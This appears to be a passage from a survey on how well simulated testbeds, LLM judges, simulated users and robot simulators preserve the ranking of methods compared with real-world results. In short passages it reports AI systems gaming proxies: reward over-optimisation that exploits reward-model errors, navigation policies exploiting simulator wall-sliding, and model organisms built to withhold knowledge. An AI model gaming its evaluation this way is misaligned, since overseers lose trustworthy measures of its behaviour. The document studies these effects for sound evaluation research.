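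Glynn and Juneja also found that, even without systematic error, no procedure can guarantee a low risk of a wrong choice after a finite expected number of runs if scores have no upper bound and nothing else is known to restrict how they vary. A very rare, enormous outcome could change a method's average without appearing in the sample. Knowing a suitable bound on the scores makes the guarantee possible. Refusal rates have such a bound because each request counts as 0 or 1, but the total damage from rare accidents may not.

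### How much a ranking is worth

A simple model shows how a testbed's accuracy trades off against the number of methods it can test. Let T be a method's testbed score and S its target score, both in standard deviations from the average, and let them follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Then

S = r × T + an error that is independent of T.

A team that tests n methods and picks the one with the highest T therefore gets, on average,

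expected gain = r × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate m(n) by (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. This is 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand. The table gives the expected gain over a method drawn at random.

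| Methods tested | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 3.47 |

Testing ten methods at r = 0.9 gains 1.39, slightly more than the 1.30 from testing a thousand at r = 0.4. The weaker testbed would need about 2,300 methods to match that gain. Under this model, the two correlations correspond to pairwise decision accuracies of 86% and 63%. The expected regrets differ much more than the gains. Regret is 0.15 for the pool of ten, whose best method would have gained 1.54, and 1.95 for the pool of a thousand, because the larger pool contained a much better method.

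These gains are in standard deviations of the target score, so a team can't tell from the ranking alone how much they are worth. If the methods' target scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a gain of 1.39 is about 7 points. If the standard deviation is half a point, the same gain is about 0.7 points and may be too small to justify the testing.

Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2019), in *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model*, study teams that choose a shortlist, for example of robot controllers tuned in simulation. They count a shortlist of m candidates as a success if at least one belongs to the best share α of all possible candidates. Increasing transformations of either score don't affect the probability of success, so the scores themselves need not be normal as long as such transformations can make them jointly normal. If nothing is known about the distributions, however,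 the guaranteed probability of success falls to

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ,

which is what a random choice would achieve. A single pick is then guaranteed only a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. Even this assumes that the testbed's error is independent of a method's true quality. A testbed that systematically favours bad methods can do worse than chance.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applies the same reasoning to drug discovery. During the 1980s and 1990s, new techniques let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley suggest that cheaper tests may have been worse at predicting what works in patients. They define a test's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of candidates would match that of a later, more definitive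 measure, given large enough samples. This is rank preservation, although they measure it with Pearson's r.

In their simulations, raising the correlation by 0.1 often increased the share of chosen drugs that succeed more than screening ten times as many candidates did. The simpler model above gives a similar result. Starting from 1,000 methods at r = 0.4, raising r to 0.5 adds 0.32 to the gain, while testing 10,000 methods adds 0.25. But when the testbed is already accurate and there are few candidates, testing more candidates helps more than raising r.

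Using several weak tests in sequence was less efficient than using one strong test in a simulation where a tenth of the candidates were good enough. With one test that had a correlation of 0.9 with the final outcome, 14 candidates had to be screened for each success. With two successive tests at 0.7 the number was 33, and with three at 0.6 it was 70. Adding a second test could lower the share of successes if its results closely matched the first test's but only weakly predicted the final outcome. Agreement between two testbeds is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

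Scannell and Bosley offer their account of the industry's decline as a hypothesis. They also concede that the predictive validity of a new test is "an educated guess at best", because nobody can try a large number of candidates in people. Another weakness of the formula is that the correlation may not hold among the very highest scorers, especially once people search for methods that do well on the testbed.

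### A heart measure that gave the wrong order

In a well-known case from medicine, a plausible stand-in reversed the order. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system and cause extra beats. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Survivors with extra beats were known to have a higher risk of sudden death, so drugs that suppressed the beats looked likely to save lives. But nobody knew whether they did, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledged.

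The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Judged by extra beats, the drugs were better than the placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final death counts for two of them, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, the condition the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths.

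The evidence for using extra heartbeats as a stand-in for the risk of death had come from comparing patients, but doctors needed to compare treatments. Patients with more extra beats may well die more often, but a drug can suppress the beats and still harm the heart in another way. Similarly, a test score that tracks safe behaviour across existing models may not correctly rank training methods that change the score.

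The result also applies to a limited group. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended it from a high-risk group of heart attack survivors to people with other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

### What a worst-case bound can settle

A team that can't trust a testbed's magnitudes may still be able to defend a worst-case bound. It has to argue that, for every method M it might use,

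target score of M ≥ testbed score of M.

If the testbed score is never higher than the score in the target setting, a pass in the testbed guarantees a pass in the target setting. This lower bound is useful for release decisions no matter how far it falls below the target score.

A method that fails on the testbed may still work in the real setting, and the harder the testbed, the less we learn from a failure. A testbed on which every method scores zero satisfies the inequality, because it never overstates real performance, but it is useless for comparing methods.

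A bound is also little help in deciding which method is better. Suppose A scores 60 out of 100 in the testbed and B scores 50. A's target score is then at least 60 and B's is at least 50, so B could be up to 40 points better on the target. To conclude that A is better, the team would also need evidence that B's target score is below 60.

The inequality has to hold for each method separately, because a testbed that is harder on average can still be easier for one of them. The reason the testbed is hard also matters. For example, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds models meant to withhold what they know about hard-to-find vulnerabilities. None of the models fully retained the ability to describe these vulnerabilities, so a tool could fail to extract the knowledge because it isn't there.

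## Do simulated annotators and users rank systems as people do?

AlpacaFarm, from 2023, set the pattern for testing whether simulated people preserve a ranking of alignment methods. Dubois and colleagues ran the whole process twice for each method. Language models supplied the preference data and judged the finished model in one run, and crowdworkers did both in the other. The simulator would count as a success if the two rankings agreed, even if the models trained in it were poor.

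Every method started from LLaMA 7B, an open model, fine-tuned on 10,000 example instructions. This model wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 further instructions, and the raters marked the better answer in each pair. Each finished model then answered 805 instructions, and its score was its win rate against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The crowdworkers' preferences between the paired answers cost $3,000, and their judgments of each finished model cost another $242.

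The simulated crowd has 13 annotators, each a combination of a language model and a prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003. The prompts differ in format and in the number of worked examples, and two of them tell GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. For the training data, Dubois and colleagues also replace half of the labels with coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the annotator's choice, so this flips 25% of the labels.

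They leave out the flips when the annotators judge finished models, because the flips would not affect the order. If the annotators prefer a model's answer with probability p, random flips change this to

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p,

which halves every gap between models but never reverses one.

The table shows the ten systems that have both scores. Dubois and colleagues did not train the four marked with an asterisk, so only the judges differ between those systems' two scores. SFT 10k is the common starting model, and SFT 52k was trained on more example answers. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n answers, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer in each pair.

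| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Simulated rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4* | 79.0 | 69.8 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT* | 61.4 | 52.9 | 2 | 3 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 | 5 | 5 |
| SFT 52k | 39.2 | 40.7 | 6 | 7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 | 44.3 | 7 | 6 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Davinci001* | 24.4 | 32.5 | 9 | 9 |
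| LLaMA 7B* | 11.3 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |

The simulated win rates are often wrong, by more than eight points for PPO and nine for GPT-4, but the order is nearly right. Only two of the 45 pairs of systems flip, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/990 = 0.98. Without the asterisked systems, six remain and one pair flips, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

The evidence is thinner than these figures suggest. The simulator flipped only one pair among the six, SFT 10k and SFT 52k, and neither of those models learned from preferences. It put the four that did (PPO, best-of-1,024, expert iteration and binary FeedME) in the right order, but a random ranking would do the same one time in 24. It also put SFT 10k above binary FeedME by only a tenth of a point, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If it had ranked that pair the other way, ρ for the six would have been 0.83.

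The panel also lacks a human score for DPO, one of the top methods in simulation, where it tied with PPO at 46.8%. We therefore don't know whether people would rate the two equally. Two weaker methods have no human score either, because they did poorly during development. If the simulation underrated one of them, this comparison could not show it.

The other flip, between PPO and ChatGPT, may be due more to the human ranking than to the simulated one. Dubois and colleagues doubt that their small PPO model was really better than ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the simulated annotators. In a related evaluation without the limit, ChatGPT's win rate was 89%, against 44% for PPO. Agreement with crowdworkers therefore shows that the simulator reproduces their preferences,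 including a preference for length, but doesn't show that the best answers win.

### Why agreement on single answers is not enough

The most useful result in AlpacaFarm comes from a simpler simulator that failed, a single GPT-4 prompt that Dubois and colleagues tried before the 13 annotators. Simulated raters are usually tested on how often they agree with people, and on that test the prompt did about as well as a person. It agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of answer pairs, while a further crowdworker agreed with that majority on 66%.

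But the single GPT-4 prompt gave a misleading picture of the training methods. With human preferences, pushing a model towards higher reward scores raised its win rate at first and then lowered it. This over-optimisation happens because the reward model is an imperfect estimate of what people want, and a method that searches hard enough finds answers that exploit its mistakes. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall however hard the methods searched. Best-of-1,024 came out far ahead of PPO, although PPO was better with human preferences.

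The likely explanation is that GPT-4's labels were too consistent. Dubois and colleagues found that a single annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, but only 10% of the time for the GPT-4 prompt. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, so they probably produced a more accurate reward model, which gave best-of-1,024 fewer mistakes to exploit. The simulator's error therefore favoured the method that relied most on the reward model. Unequal errors like this can reverse a ranking, and checking individual labels would not reveal them.

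Dubois and colleagues reproduced over-optimisation only after they randomly flipped some of the simulated labels. Using 13 different annotators was not enough, since win rates under best-of-n kept rising. They tried flipping none, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the effect. They therefore fitted the noise to a pattern they already knew from the human data, which is weaker evidence than if the simulator had predicted it. The same rate may not suit another task or a larger model. Real raters also probably disagree more about close pairs than about obvious ones, while random flips affect both equally.

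Even with the repaired simulator, not every setting carried over to human data. The best penalty strength β for PPO was 0.002 in simulation and 0.02 with human preferences. A team that used AlpacaFarm to choose PPO would still have had to retune it on human data.

The more faithful simulator also trained worse models. Dubois and colleagues took PPO models trained on different preferences and had people judge them all.

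| Training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human preferences | 55% |
| PPO on the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT 10k, the starting model | 44% |
| PPO on the 13 noisy annotators | 43% |

The noisy annotators were better for choosing which method to use once a team collects human data, but training on their labels left the model no better than it was at the start. A team that wants to deploy a model without collecting human data is better off using the consistent labels.

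### LLM judges and human voters

Many leaderboards now use LLM judges to rank models without any training step, so their rankings can be compared directly with human votes. The largest source of votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and pick the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines judges that compare every model with one fixed reference model, called the anchor, as AlpacaFarm does with Davinci003. The average τ between the judged rankings and the Arena ranking was only 0.48, so about 74% of model pairs were in the same order in both. The choice of anchor made some difference, since τ was 0.53 with QwQ 32B and 0.43 with Athene V2 Chat.

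The same rankings had an average τ of 0.90 with the judge's ranking from direct comparisons between the models. Using an anchor therefore changed the judge's ranking much less than replacing the judge with people. The judge's ranking is repeatable but differs from the target, though some of the difference may come from the questions, since Arena visitors ask their own.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, removes that complication. Five LLM judges gave verdicts on about 4,000 Arena comparisons that people had already voted on, covering nine systems. Agreement was better but still fell short of the study's threshold. Even without the judge that agreed least with the voters, the median τ was 0.778, equivalent to ranking four of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order.

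Haiku and Flash-Lite, two inexpensive models, agreed with the voters more closely than Anthropic's larger, more capable Opus and Sonnet did. According to the study, this means their preferences are more like those of Arena voters, not that they are more correct. The cheaper judges are therefore the better choice here for predicting what users will like, but a team can't tell from these votes which judge to use to find the most accurate system.

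Nine systems are also too few to explain the disagreement. For each judge, the study simulated random errors at that judge's rate of disagreement with the voters. The real τ always fell within the range these errors produced. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* looks at results for each provider to separate random errors from a consistent preference for one company's models. None of these figures covers models that developers have tuned to score well with a particular judge.

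### User simulators that change the level

Simulating a user is harder than judging, because the simulator has to play a person through a whole conversation, and each message affects what the system does next. Simulated users are now a standard way to test AI agents. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight booking or return a purchase. The agent talks to the customer and edits a database, and it passes if the database ends in the right state.

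Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose language models played the customer, and its highest success rate with a simulator was 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models built specifically to imitate people than with real people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following the instructions for the role.

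The simulated customers were too helpful. GPT-4o, for example, wrote messages of three words or fewer in 1% of its turns and was polite in 49%, compared with 29% and 15% for people. In one task, a human customer returning an air purifier took eight turns and gave details only when asked, while GPT-4o finished in three.

People talked to only one agent, so these results concern the level of success and not how agents rank. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the simulations with a second agent, Gemini-3.1-Pro, and found that the ranking of five simulators by their resemblance to people was largely unchanged. This does not show whether people and simulators would agree on which agent is better.

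*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also kept the agent fixed, using GPT-4o. On 115 retail tasks, its success rate was 67.0% when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With only one agent, this comparison again couldn't test whether changing the simulator changes how agents rank. A shift that is the same for every agent doesn't affect their ranking, but if two developers test their agents with different simulators, one agent can appear nine points better because of the simulator alone.

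The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks the agent never completed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed, so the simulated success rate on this set is 50% by design. The overall rate with American participants was 45.2%, but the rates at each level differed from the simulated ones by an average of 15 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

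Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the tasks were sorted using the same five runs that supplied the simulated success rates. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked.

That problem does not explain the differences between groups of people, since every group did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with simulated users differed from results with people by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulator may therefore rank agents correctly for one group of users and not for another, although nobody has tested this with more than one agent.

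Agents may rank differently with simulated customers than with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but in only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the user was at fault, for instance by misunderstanding the task or only partly following it. An agent that rarely makes mistakes with the database could therefore rank first in simulation, while one that is better at helping confused customers ranks first with people.

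Telling simulators to behave more like people has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, about twice as often as people. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

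Ranking agents by tau-bench's automatic database check could also give a different order from ranking them by users' opinions, even if real people took part in every conversation. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those the check marked as successes.

### User simulators tested on the order

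Two studies compared several systems with both real and simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. Some people worked through a mathematics problem with the assistant as a tutor, others wrote a document with its help, and they rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations, and a version of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

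A simulator with no information about the individual user's style ranked the tutors almost exactly as people did, with a ρ of 0.967. On document writing, the same simulator reached only 0.217 and put 15 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the opposite order from people. This difference is largely due to how widely the assistants' human ratings were spread. The tutors' ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, with several wide gaps. In document writing, seven of the nine assistants scored between 8.45 and 8.82, and only two small Phi-3 models were clearly worse.

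Those two models also show how much the choice of statistic matters. Pearson's r for document writing was 0.919 because the simulator, like people, rated the Phi-3 models low. It did not order the other seven as people had, but with 51 conversations per assistant, another group of people might well have ordered them differently too. When two people worked on the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time.

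Dou and colleagues also gave the simulator a profile of each user, such as how long their messages were and how they responded to feedback. They report that this raised ρ from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. These figures compare 27 groups, made by splitting each assistant's conversations by difficulty or type of document. Across the nine whole assistants, the profiles lowered ρ from 0.967 to 0.883 in tutoring and raised it from 0.217 to 0.367 in document writing, which is still weak. A team choosing an assistant needs the figures for whole assistants, and the profiles did not clearly improve those.

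The profiles may also leak information about the assistant being ranked. GPT-4o wrote each profile from a real conversation with the same assistant that the simulator later tested. If a bad assistant had made the user terse or critical, the profile could have made the simulated user terse or critical too. A new assistant has no such conversations, so the simulator might rank it less accurately than the validation suggests.

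*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of mistake and compared six simulators. The nine agents in the study built things such as web apps, games and designs. The human ranking came from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. An LLM judge labelled each user reaction, and an agent's score rose when users accepted its work and fell when they corrected or rejected it.

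The table shows how well each simulator did on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranking score combines Kendall's τ with a measure of whether the gaps between agents were the right relative size. The other two columns show whether simulated users behaved like real ones as a group, and whether each kept to the goals, requirements and manner of the person it imitated. The first three simulators use profiles and run on different language models, named in brackets.

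| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Likeness as a group | Likeness to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based (Sonnet 5) | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based (Terra) | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based (Luna) | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| tau²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

SimulatorArena's method ranked the agents most accurately, with a τ of 0.67, or six flipped pairs out of 36. The Sonnet 5 simulator was more like people, both as a group and individually, but its τ was 0.44, or ten flipped pairs. Across all six simulators, the ranking score has almost no correlation with group likeness (ρ = −0.06) and a moderate one with individual likeness (ρ = 0.49). Six simulators are too few to establish either relationship, but these results don't support choosing a simulator by how human it seems.

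Even the best τ may be inflated, because the same LLM judge labelled the reactions of real and simulated users. If it mislabelled certain reactions in both groups, those errors would have made the two rankings more alike.

A lifelike simulated user can hide a difference between agents. In one example, the simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent produced both image files. The other wrote only prompts that the user could paste into an image generator, and left the workspace empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If this happens often, simulated users will not rate a better agent higher for doing the work.

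Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also introduced faults on purpose, for example by telling the simulated user to excuse one chosen agent's errors. Three earlier sets of checks for simulators, including SimulatorArena's, missed this favouritism, as did the researchers' own measures of how closely simulated users resemble people as a group. Comparing the simulated user's ranking of the agents with the human ranking did reveal it, but τ fell by only 0.04 on average, which is less than one more flipped pair among nine agents would cause.

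## What has robotics learnt about simulators that rank policies correctly?

A control policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Roboticists can check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a real robot, so robotics has the longest record of paired measurements, including both successes and failures.

### Nine navigation models in a scanned room

Kadian and colleagues asked whether the results of a 2019 competition in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, would hold on a real robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, imported the scans into Habitat, and matched the simulated robot's size and camera to those of a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot.

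The task was to drive to a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it. Nine navigation models, all trained in simulation, made five trips three times each in every layout, in both the real room and its simulated copy. The starting points and goals were the same in both, so each of the 405 real runs had a simulated counterpart. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

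The researchers then computed the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, which is their name for Pearson's correlation between the nine models' simulated and real scores. They computed it for success rate and for SPL, which gives a successful trip less credit the longer its route was compared with the shortest one.

With the competition's settings, the coefficient was only 0.18 for success. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, although their real success rates varied widely. For SPL, the coefficient was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models were in the opposite order in simulation and in reality.

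One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games to make control smoother for players. Models trained by reinforcement learning exploited this by driving into obstacles and sliding around them. Habitat measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, so the recorded route could cut through the wall and look very short. The real robot couldn't slide this way because it stops when its bumper touches something.

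Kadian and colleagues tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best version, which had no sliding and no movement error, raised the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.60 to 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the flipped pairs from nine to five. One model trained with sliding tied for second by SPL under the competition's settings but came sixth in the real room. With sliding off, it also came sixth in simulation.

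The researchers kept the setting that predicted best, in which the simulated robot moved without error. This was less realistic than letting it drift a little, and the error model they discarded came from measurements of this type of robot. They suspect that the model didn't match conditions in their room. Some realism did matter, since deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces lowered the coefficient by 23%.

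The evidence for removing sliding is stronger than the evidence for removing movement error. Sliding gives an advantage that no real robot can have, so there was reason to remove it before anyone saw a correlation. The case for removing movement error rests on the fit to nine models, and the researchers measured the improvement on the same nine. The usual 95% interval around the correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, even without allowing for the choice among 22 versions.

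The tuning also did not change which model a team would have picked by SPL. The best model in the real room already ranked first in simulation under the competition's settings, so selection regret was zero before and after tuning. Its lead in simulation grew from 0.01 to 0.06, so the choice depended less on luck.

### SIMPLER and the problem of appearance

Kadian's models could exploit Habitat's flaws because they had trained in it. Li and colleagues studied robot-arm policies trained on recordings of real robots. Such policies can't have learned a simulator's flaws, but its images differ from those recordings, and some policies handle the difference better than others.

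The SIMPLER simulator copies the test setups of two robots, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. The main comparison used six policies on the Google Robot: three checkpoints of RT-1, taken at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end, plus RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base. The tasks were to pick up a Coke can, move one object near another, and open or close a drawer.

The first problem was control, because the same command could move the real and simulated arms differently. The researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and measured

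control error = average error in the gripper's position + average error in its rotation.

They then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce this error. Before the adjustment, the simulated arm missed the can when replaying a successful grasp. The adjustment also improved the ranking, as measured by mean maximum rank violation, which weights each misordered pair of policies by the gap in their real performance. On the can task, this was 0.031 with the tuned joints, compared with 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate settings.

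To make the simulator look like the real scene, the researchers placed a photograph of that scene behind the simulated objects, projected real textures onto the objects and recoloured the robot arm. They compared this method with two others. One randomises the scene's appearance and averages the results. The other needs no simulator and measures how well a policy predicts the movements in recordings that were not in its training data.

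| Way of ranking the six policies | Mean maximum rank violation | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| SIMPLER, randomised appearance | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| SIMPLER, matched appearance | 0.056 | 0.924 |

The good result for matched appearance comes partly from easy comparisons, since almost any test should rank a fully trained RT-1 above one that has barely started training.

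Making only part of the scene realistic could bring simulated success rates closer to real ones but make the ranking worse. In a test of three policies on the drawer tasks, the two rates differed by 27.2 points when nothing matched, and the rank violation was 0.087. Adding the real background and the drawer's real texture, but leaving the arm unmatched, reduced the difference to 25.3 points but raised the violation to 0.142. Matching the arm as well reduced them to 13.6 points and 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that policies do badly when parts of a scene look inconsistent. Three policies form only three pairs, so this is weak evidence about which parts matter.

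Errors in the simulated physics did less harm. Changing the can's weight, the gripper's friction or the stiffness of the drawer's joints moved success rates by up to 15%, but SIMPLER still ranked the policies well.

The half-trained RT-1 and Octo-Base were the most sensitive to visual differences. Octo-Base never succeeded with the original simulated arm, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the recoloured arms. RT-1-X was much less affected. The researchers then checked this on the real arm by covering it in gift wrap, and Octo-Base's performance fell more than RT-1-X's. This is better evidence for the simulator than a high correlation with existing results, because the prediction came before the real test.

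### Newer policies and other robots

SIMPLER's visual matching has done less well in another simulator. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *WorldEval*, applied it to RoboTwin, which simulates the same two-armed robot they used in their laboratory. Over three tasks, the average rank violation was 0.261 and Pearson's r was 0.411. They didn't have the robots to test SIMPLER itself, and they were comparing the approach with their own method. Still, the result suggests that visual matching does not make every simulator reliable.

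*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested SIMPLER and two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. Its five policies were all newer than those in the original SIMPLER study, and its real tests used a different robot. It varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects in nine tabletop tasks. The table shows averages over these changes, except that SIMPLER was not tested with new objects.

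| Simulator | Spearman's ρ | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after light fine-tuning | 0.875 | 0.015 |

The real ranking is uncertain too. Each policy had about 45 real runs for each kind of change, so if two policies each succeed about half the time, the measured difference between their success rates has a standard error of roughly ten percentage points. The simulators also differed less in which policy they ranked first than ρ suggests. VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked π₀.₅ first under all four kinds of change, and it was the best on the real robot under three of them.

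The first of two steps is to choose a simulator in which the changes that hurt policies most are the same as in reality. On the real robot, new objects hurt policies most, followed by new layouts. REALM was the only one of the three simulators to reproduce this order, and it also ranked the policies most accurately. Replacing the banana in one REALM task with a carrot, a hotdog or other objects changed the success rates but not the order of the policies, which suggests that the exact object matters less than the simulator.

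The second part is to fine-tune every policy on a few demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there. This reduces the disadvantage of policies for which the simulated images are especially unfamiliar. For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues propose training language models on a benchmark's subject before testing them. Fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse at showing which changes hurt each policy than it was with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had started to memorise the simulated task. Some policies succeeded less often after fine-tuning, but its purpose was to make the comparison more accurate. As in the navigation study, the researchers chose the number of demonstrations using the same policies on which they report the improvement.

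The choice of scenes can also change how a simulator ranks policies. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, built 70 simulated scenes from a collection of real robot videos. All the policies they compared scored much higher on SIMPLER's four scenes, which imitate the same collection. X-VLA was one of the two best policies on the 70 scenes but scored 0% on scenes from another collection, where RoboVLM led with 19%. A ranking from one set of scenes may therefore not hold for a robot in a different kitchen or laboratory. The researchers checked their simulated results against reality on only one task, with three policies.

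### Simulators learned from video

Since 2025, many groups have replaced hand-built simulators with world models, networks that learn from robot videos to generate what the camera would see next. This way, researchers don't have to model the objects or measure their friction. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

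These simulators often make policies look too good. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), this happens because a world model may show a finished task after the robot has missed its grasp. For the baseline models in that study, the relation between generated and true success rates was roughly

generated rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087.

A policy that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that always succeeds would score about right. Along this line, better policies still score higher, and the gaps between them shrink only slightly. But the "true" success rates came from a conventional simulator, so the real error may differ.

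Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, compared policies' scores in a world model with their scores on real robots. They tested four types of policy at several stages of training, with 20 starting positions for each of four tasks. Policies scored slightly too high in the world model on three of the tasks, but simulated and real scores were strongly correlated. The researchers claim only that a policy that does substantially better in the simulator is likely to do better in reality. All the starting positions were within the range covered by the world model's training data.

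Other studies report the same pattern on easier or smaller sets of policies. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to one policy's movements and overestimated how well the noisy versions would do, but still ranked the least noisy version first. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two world models made tasks easier for three policies, and further training one of the world models improved its ranking of the policies.

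But world models can get the order wrong, particularly among the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies against a conventional simulator and ranked them all correctly. A second world model in the same study had a ρ of 0.90 but underrated the three strongest policies by increasing amounts.

| True success rate | Rate in the second world model |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
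| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy therefore came last of the three, and a developer choosing among them would have picked the wrong one despite the high overall correlation.

Reducing computation can also reverse the ranking of two policies. World models of this kind refine each image over several passes. When *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) cut the number of passes to two, Octo ranked above OpenVLA in some models, the reverse of their order on the real robot, while others kept the correct order.

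Some of the highest correlations come from an easier test in which the policy never responds to the generated images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gave its world model the starting image and recorded movements from matched real-robot sessions with six policies. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and a rank violation of only 0.002. But this method still requires running each policy on a real robot to record its movements. The movements may also reveal the outcome, for example if the robot goes back for a second grasp.

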